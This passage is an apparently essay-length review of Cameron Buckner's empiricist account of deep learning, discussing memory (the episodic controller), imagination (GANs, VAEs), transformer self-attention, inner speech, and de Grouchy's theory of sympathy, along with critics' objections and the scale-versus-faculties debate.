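Buckner pairs memory with Ibn Sina, the Persian philosopher and physician also known as Avicenna, who died in 1037. According to Veselý, Ibn Sina located memory in a series of brain chambers that process sensory input in stages and fit it into what the person already knows. A thing's emotional charge plays an important part in this process. Ibn Sina's best-known example is a sheep that senses a wolf's hostility, which is not a color or a shape.

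Buckner acknowledges that the anatomy is wrong. In a passage that Rushing and Herrmann quote from the book, he credits Ibn Sina with "a hierarchical, information-processing model" that turns sensory information into more and more abstract forms. That description fits a convolutional network equally well, so it adds little to an account of memory in particular. Buckner also borrows a more distinctive idea, that what an artificial memory stores should depend partly on how much it matters to the agent.

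### The episodic controller

One of the book's examples of a network with memory is DeepMind's episodic controller, a reinforcement learning system, meaning that it learns from rewards. Blundell, Uria and colleagues designed it as a simple model of the hippocampus (*Model-Free Episodic Control*, 2016). Other deep reinforcement learning systems of the time needed tens of millions of interactions with an Atari game, or hundreds of hours of play, to reach human level. They could find a good move early, but gradient descent changed their behavior only slowly.

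The controller writes its experiences into a table instead. At the end of each game it works backward through what happened and calculates the return for each step *t*, which is the total reward that followed:

R(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

Here *r* is the reward at a given step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The controller then updates the table entry Q(s, a) for the state *s* it was in and the action *a* it took:

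- If there is no entry yet, Q(s, a) ← R(t).
- If there is one, Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), R(t)}.

The table therefore holds the best return the agent has ever got from that action in that state. If the agent has turned left at a junction three times and got returns of 2, 7 and 4, the entry is 7.

In a state it has never visited, the controller averages the entries of the *k* most similar states:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/k) [Q(s₁, a) + … + Q(sₖ, a)]

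Suppose *k* is 3, and the three most similar junctions have entries of 7, 4 and 1 for turning left and 3, 3 and 3 for turning right. The estimates are 4 and 3, so the agent turns left. It takes the action with the highest estimate except 0.5% of the time, when it chooses at random.

This design lets the agent repeat a success the next time it plays, but it also makes the agent overoptimistic, because a stored value can never go down. An action that once succeeded by luck keeps its high value. Blundell and colleagues accept that the rule doesn't suit tasks where chance plays a large part. When they tried storing the return itself instead of the best one so far, the early results were worse.

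In each of five Atari games, the controller at first learned faster than the three other learning systems it was tested against, though some of them eventually overtook it on *Q\*bert* and *River Raid*. Atari games suit a table because the same situations recur. Depending on the game, 10% to 60% of the situations the agent met were already in memory.

A three-dimensional maze called Labyrinth was a harder test, because fewer than 0.1% of situations recurred exactly. In one level the agent had to collect apples and avoid lemons. The controller performed as well after fewer than 3 million frames as A3C, a leading system of the time, did after over 40 million steps. In another level, colored cues showed the way to a single apple. The controller needed 20 to 30 million frames to earn more than it lost, and A3C never managed it.

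These results support Buckner's argument because the table is about as domain-general as a component can be. The same rule works for any game, without built-in knowledge of objects such as apples. The experiment also supports his view that faculties have to cooperate. The controller needs a way of encoding images to find similar states, and Blundell and colleagues compared two. One compressed the pixels into 64 numbers at random, and the other used a network that had learned to summarize images. The choice made little difference in most of the Atari games, where situations repeated, but the learned encoding did better in the maze, where they rarely did.

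Blundell and colleagues measured how fast the controller learned each game, but they did not test for interference, that is, whether learning one game made it worse at another it had already learned. A table should suffer less interference, since writing one entry doesn't change the others, but its space is limited. When the table is full, the controller deletes the least recently used entry, however valuable it is. The controller therefore captures only half of Ibn Sina's idea, because reward determines which memories guide action but not which ones are kept.

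Reward in a game is also a poor substitute for felt significance. In the Brain Inspired interview, Buckner calls emotional response perhaps the weakest point of recent deep learning. Game designers supply a score, whereas in everyday life people use hunger, fear and attachment to judge what matters. He adds that people pursue bad proxies too, such as likes on social media.

The comparison between the controller and the brain is promising but incomplete. Rats with damage to the hippocampus are worse at finding a hidden platform. After a reward, cells in a healthy rat's hippocampus replay the route in reverse, much as the controller works backward through a game. Blundell and colleagues knew of no experiment on whether the rat's replay serves the same function.

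### How much experience a child has

The controller's speed is relevant to a common complaint that networks need far more examples than people do. ImageNet, a standard training collection, has 14 million labeled pictures. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. People can learn a new handwritten character from one example.

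In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets six or seven thousand views of it, many from different angles, though common sense might count them all as one example. The brain then replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and sometimes invents new ones. Recordings from sleeping rats show them exploring routes through a maze that they never took while awake. Buckner concludes that ten minutes with the toy might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

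Buckner is right that seeing a toy should count as more than one training example, but his own count is hard to defend as a basis for comparison with networks. Successive views of one toy are much alike, so they probably teach less than the same number of pictures of different toys. Counting replays raises the totals on both sides, because networks also go over their training data many times.

The reply is even weaker for Go, where the comparison already counts whole games for both players. AlphaGo played 2,000 times as many games as Lee could have, so Lee would have had to replay every game of his life about 2,000 times to make up the difference.

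A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the further objection that someone replaying a memory is not paying attention to the world, so in people replay replaces new sensory data instead of adding to it. This seems right about daydreaming but is less convincing about sleep, when there is little new sensory data to lose.

Buckner has a better answer about handwriting. Adults who learn a character from one example have had years of practice with other characters. The rival computer models that match them rely on knowledge that programmers wrote in by hand, and he thinks the human genome is probably too small to hold anything so specific. He argues that people's quick learning can't count against networks until someone finds out how much practice people need first. But empiricists can't claim that a child's experience is enough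 until that is known, either. Buckner points to networks that learn more efficiently from video or with stored episodes, but these don't show that networks can fully close the gap with people.

### Fodor's two problems for Hume

Some memories are partly imagined. In the Brain Inspired interview, Buckner gives the example of remembering a typical Thanksgiving dinner, which may be a blend of ten real ones. He still thinks it is useful to separate memory from imagination, since recalling this morning's breakfast is very different from picturing a unicorn on a roof.

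For Hume, imagination is what allows a mind stocked only by the senses to go beyond them. Georgia State University's Daniel Weiskopf, who commented on Buckner's book at a 2024 roundtable, picks out two of the problems that Fodor raised for Hume in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*:

- **Instantiation.** If someone associates bells with food, the thought of a bell has to bring up a thought of food. But nothing in the idea of a bell records what followed bells in the past, so something else has to make that history effective.
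- **Compositionality.** People can combine concepts they already have into new ones, and do so systematically. Hume has to explain how.

Hume gives both jobs to the imagination. It leads the mind from the bell to the food, and it combines things people have seen into the idea of a New Jerusalem with golden streets and ruby walls. He admits that its workings "cannot be explained by the utmost efforts of human understanding". In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner looks to generative networks for the explanation.

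### Networks that generate

A convolutional network turns a detailed image into a short list of numbers that captures the image's general features. Engineers think of this list as a point in a "latent space". Generative networks work in the opposite direction, starting from a point in latent space and filling in details such as pose, color and lighting until they have a complete image.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to do this through a contest. A generator G turns random numbers *z* into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. In the original design, both affect the same quantity:

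V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real photographs *x* in the first term and over random numbers *z* in the second. V is high when D classifies the photographs as real and the generated images as fake. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it, so the generator's images become harder to tell from photographs.

A variational autoencoder learns by compressing images. An encoder turns an image *x* into a short message *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the message. Training reduces the cost

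KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − E[log p(x|z)]

The first term measures how much the distribution of the encoder's messages for this image, q(z|x), differs from a fixed distribution p(z) that all images share. The second term grows when the decoder rebuilds the image badly. After training, the decoder can turn a message drawn at random from p(z) into a new image. The learned encoding in the episodic controller came from a network of this kind, so the same mechanism can support both memory and imagination.

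Buckner thinks GANs solve the first problem on Fodor's list of things empiricists cannot explain, which Buckner describes as producing examples of abstract categories. GANs produce convincing faces of people who don't exist, without any innate knowledge of faces. Latent space also allows more deliberate invention, since moving a point in one direction may rotate the pictured object, and adding or subtracting points can combine features. When Buckner gave an early text-to-image program Hume's phrase "winged horses, fiery dragons, and monstrous giants", it returned dreamlike pictures with recognizable parts of each.

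Another item on the list is making decisions in new situations by simulating what would happen. Buckner sees something much like Hume's solution in DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents (2017). These agents learn to predict how their environment will respond to their actions. Before acting, they generate sequences of events that haven't happened and use them to choose what to do. AlphaZero also looks ahead, but its programmers gave it the rules of the game, so an agent that learns to predict consequences is a better example for an empiricist.

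Veselý notes that little evidence suggests human imagination works like these networks, and that Buckner claims only that networks can perform some of its functions. He also thinks Buckner says too little about Hume's account of belief, which is supposed to explain the difference between picturing something and taking it to be real. A GAN has nothing that corresponds to this difference.

### From bells to food

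Weiskopf objects that a GAN doesn't address the instantiation problem, because it can go from the general concept of a bell to a picture of some bell, whereas Fodor wanted to know how the mind goes from a bell to food. Buckner and Weiskopf disagree partly about what Fodor's problem was. Buckner describes it as producing examples of a category, and Weiskopf describes it as implementing an association. Weiskopf cites passages from Fodor to support his reading, and if that reading is right, GANs are the wrong example.

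Buckner does not seem to have replied in print, but he has other examples available. In an ordinary neural network, past pairings of bells and food change the weights so that the input "bell" produces the output "food". The connections store this history, so the idea of a bell doesn't need to. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the book's first chapter, Buckner mentions a more specific mechanism, though for another purpose. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found it in parts of language models that they call induction heads. When a word appears a second time in a text, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to produce that again. Some induction heads also do this when the earlier words were only similar.

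This is a real mechanism for passing from one item to the next, and it works without anyone building in knowledge of bells. It may not defend Hume's own account, though. Weiskopf points out that Fodor discussed how neural networks could handle the problem and thought they differed from Hume on this point. But if Hume can appeal to faculties, as Buckner argues, a network's weights and induction heads could be part of how one of those faculties works.

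### Cubes behind spheres

Compositionality is the harder problem. Buckner calls DALL-E and similar text-to-image systems "perhaps the most impressive achievements of compositionality in artificial systems to date", because their pictures depend on how the words in a prompt are related. Weiskopf doubts that the pictures depend enough on those relations.

Simple arithmetic in latent space shows why relations are difficult to represent. Adding the points for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" gives the same total whichever object is red. "Cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" also have the same total, because they contain the same three words. A system has to represent how things are related, as well as which things are present. Buckner recognized this difficulty, and Weiskopf quotes his remark in the book that, without explicit relations, the networks' products lack the "glue" to hold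 new combinations together.

Many text-to-image systems of the period relied on CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. Weiskopf reports a 2023 study by Martha Lewis and colleagues that tested CLIP on three kinds of description. It was right more than 92% of the time on single objects, such as a red cube. With two objects of different colors, it was right on 31.4% of new combinations. On relations such as "cube behind cylinder", it got none of the new combinations right. After further training on a tiny world of blocks, it scored perfectly on the training examples and zero on the rest, which suggests that it had memorized the training examples.

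In another study that he cites, also from 2023, Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman asked DALL-E 2 for scenes in which people or objects stood in a given relation, such as one hanging over or helping another. People who judged the 1,350 images agreed that they matched the prompt only 22.2% of the time on average. The best relations, including touching and kicking, reached about 40%. Even these results may partly depend on how familiar the scenes were, since "child touching a bowl" was easy and "monkey touching an iguana" was hard. Other studies found similar trouble with negation and number. A program that automatically searched for CLIP's mistakes found that CLIP treated tables with few cups and tables with many cups as nearly the same.

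These results were a good reason to doubt the book's praise when it appeared. They show that a system can produce beautiful pictures of new combinations while mostly ignoring how the parts are related. But DALL-E 2 and the versions of CLIP in these studies are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of what image models can do today. Weiskopf concluded that no known style of transformer was likely to explain everyday human imagination. That was too strong an inference from a few designs, most of which encoded text the same way. Buckner had been more cautious in 2021, when he called it an open empirical question whether networks could form new combinations as needed.

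Better scores would answer Weiskopf's point about performance, but not his point about training. Buckner himself requires a model of the mind to learn from something like human experience. Engineers might teach a network about relations by choosing its training pictures carefully or by adding vastly more of them, and the network could then produce excellent pictures. But to explain how a child comes to understand "the cube behind the sphere", it would have to learn this from roughly what a child sees and hears.

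## Attention, empathy and the coordination of faculties: the proposed route to rational machines

Perception, memory and imagination supply far more material than a person can use at once, so something has to select from it, and Buckner gives this job to attention. In the book's preface, he notes that psychologists have credited attention with many functions, and he argues that William James's theory has the best chance of explaining how one faculty could perform them all.

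### James on preparing the mind

James, an American philosopher and psychologist, described attention in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. In his account, the sense organs adjust, as when we turn our eyes toward something, and the mind prepares an idea of what it expects. Buckner presents James's attention as the second process, "ideational preparation". James cites the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's advice for hearing a faint overtone in a musical note. If you first play the overtone softly by itself, you can then pick it out of the note because you already have an idea for the sound to match.

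This theory might unify attention's many roles. A ready idea makes a weak stimulus easier to notice, speeds up the response to it, and can keep a goal in mind when something distracting happens. An idea of what is coming is also a kind of prediction, and Buckner adds that the theory fits the predictive methods now common in machine learning.

But James's view fits poorly with the idea that attention is a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with the "deflationary" theorists, who explain attention through other mental processes rather than a special one. Buckner allows in the first chapter that attention may be only a mode of the other faculties. If so, it is less clear how it could also control them.

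### Self-attention in three words

The networks in this chapter are transformers, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. An operation called self-attention then revises each list in light of the others. To do this, the network computes three things from each word's list: a query, a key and a value. One word's query and another word's key together determine how much the other word counts, and the other word's value is the information it contributes. For all the words at once,

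Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of words, and dividing by √d stops keys with many entries from inflating the scores. Softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Each word's output is the average of all the values, using these weights.

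In an example using the phrase "old river bank", queries and keys are single numbers, so d is 1. The query for "bank" is 2. Each value has two numbers, one for water and one for money, and "bank" is ambiguous between them.

| Word | Key | Score (2 × key) | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0, 0 |
| river | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1, 0 |
| bank | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5, 0.5 |

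The new numbers for "bank" are 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.79 for water and 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 for money, so the network now represents it mainly as a riverside. If we replace "river" with "savings", which has the same key but the value 0, 1, the two results swap. In a real transformer, the lists are much longer and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The network also runs many of these operations, or heads, in parallel. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformers*, some heads may learn to track grammar and others meaning.

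Self-attention suits Buckner's empiricism because its formula contains nothing specific to language, and vision transformers use the same operation on images. Its built-in bias is also very general. The formula ignores order, so it gives the same result when the words are rearranged as "river old bank", and engineers have to add information about word order separately. Buckner reproduces a list by the computer scientists Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio of domain-general biases, which includes this one.

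### Interest, effort and choice

The blog post *What transformers taught me about attention* calls self-attention a mathematical approximation of James's definition, but Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, finds the link between biological and artificial attention not always clear. The query is a little like James's prepared idea, since it determines which of several candidates will matter. But James thought that attending to one thing means withdrawing from others, whereas softmax gives every word some weight, and the network does this for all the words at once.

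James also thought that interest guides attention. A transformer has no interests, and its weights reflect only what reduced its errors in training. Adding interests would raise the old question about innateness. Infants could be born with an interest in faces without having an innate idea of a face, so origin empiricism might allow such an interest. But the interest would respond to a narrow range of inputs, which makes it domain-specific by Buckner's own standard.

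The largest difference concerns the will. James wrote that "volition is nothing but attention" (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Attention and consciousness*, 2022). He meant that we make a hard choice by keeping a difficult idea in mind while easier ones compete with it. A standard transformer does about the same amount of work for each new word, however hard the problem is. The nearest thing to effort may come from an experiment by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, which Buckner discusses in a later paper. They trained language models to produce meaningless dots before answering. Models that could not solve two artificial tasks without the dots reached 94 to 100% with them, apparently because the extra symbols let the network do more computation. This is effort only in the sense of doing more work, since the network has no competing inclination to overcome.

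### Many faculties in one agent

Buckner's Control Problem arises when one agent has several faculties. In a complete agent, memory and imagination might give conflicting answers, and several modules might need attention at once. Most of the models in the book add only one or two faculties. He writes that many networks have some form of memory and some have attention, but there have been few attempts to add imagination or social cognition, and no network has all the faculties he discusses. In the Brain Inspired interview, he calls such models "one-offs".

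Empiricist philosophers worried about a version of this problem. A mind has to avoid confusing what it sees with what it remembers or imagines, and Hume answered that perceptions are more forceful and vivid. Buckner grants that this answer is not an algorithm. He also mentions the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick's suggestion that an agent may learn executive control from reward, as it learns other things. A controlling network would try different ways of choosing among the other networks and keep those that work. Buckner said in 2022 that he had not seen anyone use this approach to choose between storing a memory, forming an image and talking to oneself, and he was unsure whether it would be enough.

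Buckner argues in the book that attention must help regulate the other faculties, and in the same chapter he connects attention with inner speech. He develops this connection in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft paper written after the book. The paper starts from a disagreement about why young children talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was a failed attempt at conversation that children outgrow, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent. For example, a child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which helps the child remember the order of the steps and attend to the right loop.

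Buckner proposes that a language model could do this for an artificial agent. Words are useful for coordination because every module can be trained to produce or respond to them. They also come one at a time, which forces a system with many parallel processes to settle on one thing. He is much less impressed by language models as minds in their own right. He calls them "agent smoothies", blended from the writings of millions of people, and says that in their pure form they lack lasting memories, stable goals and emotional reactions. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but if you delete the insult from the conversation, no trace of the anger remains.

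His best example is Google's Inner Monologue robot. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model reads these reports and plans the next step. Researchers asked the robot to move some colored blocks into bowls of a different color. The model listed which block should go where, chose a first move, and continued after each report of success. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system it was too heavy, the model set a new goal of finding a lighter one.

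Another example is Tree of Thoughts, a method for exploring several lines of reasoning. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The system generates possible first operations, assesses whether the numbers left after each one could still make 24, and continues only with the most promising. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of these problems unaided and 74% with this method.

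These results show that language can connect separately trained components, but the engineers solved much of the Control Problem themselves by deciding which component should produce a report, when, and how the model should use it. A rational agent would have to learn to make at least some of these decisions.

The human evidence is also mixed. In an experiment that Buckner cites, adults who had to repeat sentences became worse at finding their bearings when the task required combining the shape of a room with other cues. This suggests that language helps combine information from different sources. But some people report almost no inner speech. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan found that such people did worse on rhyming and verbal memory but showed no clear deficit in switching between tasks, where a coordinator should matter most. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among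 several. This is sensible, but it leaves open what coordinates the faculties of people who don't use it.

### Sympathy begins with the nurse

The last faculty Buckner discusses is social cognition, the ability to understand and respond to other people. According to one influential theory, it is a product of Machiavellian competition, in which primates became intelligent by learning to outwit and form alliances against one another. On this theory, the central social skill is working out what a rival believes and wants. Buckner thinks research on artificial social cognition relies on too many rationalist assumptions, and he looks to the moral philosophers Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy for an alternative based on feeling.

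Smith thought sympathy depends on imagination. We can't feel the pain of a man on the rack, but we can imagine ourselves in his place and feel something similar, though weaker. De Grouchy translated Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* into French and published her own *Letters on Sympathy* with the translation in 1798. She complained that Smith had described sympathy's effects without tracing its origin.

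She traced sympathy to bodily pain and pleasure. A wound hurts in one place but also causes general distress, which can return when we remember the pain or see signs of it in someone else. An infant has particular reason to develop these responses because its comfort and survival depend on the person who nurses it. The child sympathizes first with this person, then with others as it grows up and learns to reflect.

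Buckner supports her account with modern developmental psychology. A reader's note on the book, *Human infants are coupled in dependency with their caregivers*, quotes his claim that newborns can't yet tell where their own body ends and the caregiver's begins. If that is right, they can share a caregiver's feelings without inferring them. Smith's spectator has to imagine being someone else, which requires a distinction between self and other that a newborn may not have.

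De Grouchy is also more useful to Buckner's larger argument than Smith. A faculty for understanding people looks domain-specific, and nativists include SOCIAL BEING among their innate concepts. De Grouchy explains how the faculty could develop from pleasure, pain, memory and the circumstances of infancy. For example, an infant could learn that a smiling face usually comes with relief from hunger, without first having a concept of a person.

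Some psychologists think more than this is innate. In an interview with Social Science Bites (2026), Paul Bloom says that the foundations of empathy are "hard-wired", though he thinks a great deal also develops. Buckner can accept part of this, since he counts sympathy among the innate faculties, but he must deny that infants start with concepts or learning systems made specially for other minds. A large study failed to find that babies prefer helpful characters, which removes one piece of evidence against him but doesn't show that caregiving produces sympathy. A better test, suggested in the reader's note, is whether animals born more independent have less empathy. De Grouchy's account seems to predict that they do, at least if other things are equal.

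### Giving a machine an upbringing

Buckner proposes the same order for AI. Engineers should first build better models of human emotional reactions, then design a sequence of social experiences to refine those models, as infancy and childhood refine the reactions of humans. He points to early work in affective computing, where researchers try to build machines that recognize, express or simulate emotions, and in artificial rearing studies, where they investigate what an agent learns from a controlled upbringing.

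This is very different from giving a finished language model a social role. In a Stanford experiment that Buckner describes, researchers put 25 agents based on ChatGPT into a simulated town and gave each a paragraph about its job and relationships. The agents talked to one another and organized a Valentine's Day party. They had no upbringing, so some fairly complicated social behavior evidently doesn't require a human-like infancy. Buckner could reply that the model learned from people who had one, and that imitating what sympathetic people say is different from having sympathy. That reply is plausible, but it means the proposal needs a test that doesn't rely only on what the agent says.

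Rushing and Herrmann consider this chapter's suggestions perhaps the most novel in the book for AI researchers, but too undeveloped to guide them. I think the main gap is at the first step, giving an agent feelings that matter to it. An infant's feelings matter to it partly because it can be hungry, cold or hurt. A designer could give an agent a number that falls when its caregiver leaves, but the book's discussion of memory shows how much that number might leave out. Even if the upbringing succeeded, the agent might learn to please one caregiver without caring about anyone else.

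### What engineers can learn from the dead

Rushing and Herrmann complain more broadly that the book doesn't explain which historical ideas engineers should adopt and which to ignore. Their example is Ibn Sina. AI researchers already follow his general advice to process information in stages, and the memory systems in the book draw on more detailed work in cognitive science. Historical ideas may already have influenced AI through psychology and neuroscience, so it is hard to say what engineers would gain by going back to the original texts.

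In the Brain Inspired interview, Buckner had described a more modest role for the history of philosophy. He hoped engineers would read philosophers as a landscape painter visits the Scottish Highlands, to get a sense of what is worth painting. This is a fair account of inspiration, but it gives up most of the claim that history can guide engineers. De Grouchy offers more guidance than Ibn Sina, because her theory at least recommends an order of work that most AI laboratories don't follow.

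A more serious problem, which Veselý points out, is that nobody has implemented the DoGMA as a whole. He also wishes Buckner had discussed more rival architectures with similar ambitions. Buckner mentions several, including ACT-R and Soar, and credits them with being complete enough to run. But they usually combine networks with hand-written rules, which he wants to avoid. He admits that his own proposal is still "piecemeal in execution".

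### Scale or faculties

The main challenge from within AI comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods using more computation repeatedly outperform those programs. Taken to an extreme, this means that attention, memory and the other faculties will emerge by themselves in a large enough network, so there is no point in designing them.

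Buckner doubts that Sutton meant anything so extreme. He draws the milder lesson that a change to a network's structure is good if it lets the network turn additional computation into better performance. On this reading, improving a network's structure is compatible with scaling it up. Transformers are an example. Somebody had to invent self-attention, but it contains no knowledge of any subject, and larger transformers trained on more data have generally performed better.

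The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 don't clearly support either side. They are still largely scaled transformers, but developers train them to write out intermediate reasoning and connect them to stores of information and outside tools. Some evidence suggests that particular faculties can lag behind. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. It identifies long-term memory storage as an especially serious weakness. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is weak evidence about current systems, but Buckner would expect this unevenness if scale improves some faculties more than others.

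A Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, social cognition and executive functions. The executive functions cover much of what Buckner assigns to attention and inner speech. But the list is a scheme for testing what a system can do, and one undivided network could in principle do well on all ten. It therefore supports Buckner's choice of abilities but not his claim that each needs its own module.

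The evidence for separate modules is weaker than the evidence for general-purpose learning. Buckner notes that engineers now often prefer a pure transformer for images to one combined with a convolutional network. When a model learns to reason in steps, it does so mostly within the same network that produces its answers. Memory supports his view better, because developers often add a separate store, although it may be just a text file that the model can search. Tools fit least well, because a calculator follows explicit rules that someone wrote, so a model that uses one looks rather like the hybrids that Marcus recommends. Buckner could reply that the calculator is no more part of the model than a pocket calculator is part of its user's mind.

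Funding also affects what we can learn from these systems. In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, Weiskopf warns that vast investments depend on the success of ever larger networks. Companies have put far more money into scaling transformers than anyone has into a complete DoGMA, so the success of transformers is weak evidence that a DoGMA would fail. A fairer test would compare the two designs using the same data and computing power, and measure whether separate modules for memory or imagination improve performance on tasks new to both.

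Even that would be a test of engineering. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Buckner and the philosopher Raphaël Millière discuss whether such systems could help model human cognition if researchers suitably constrained their design and learning conditions.
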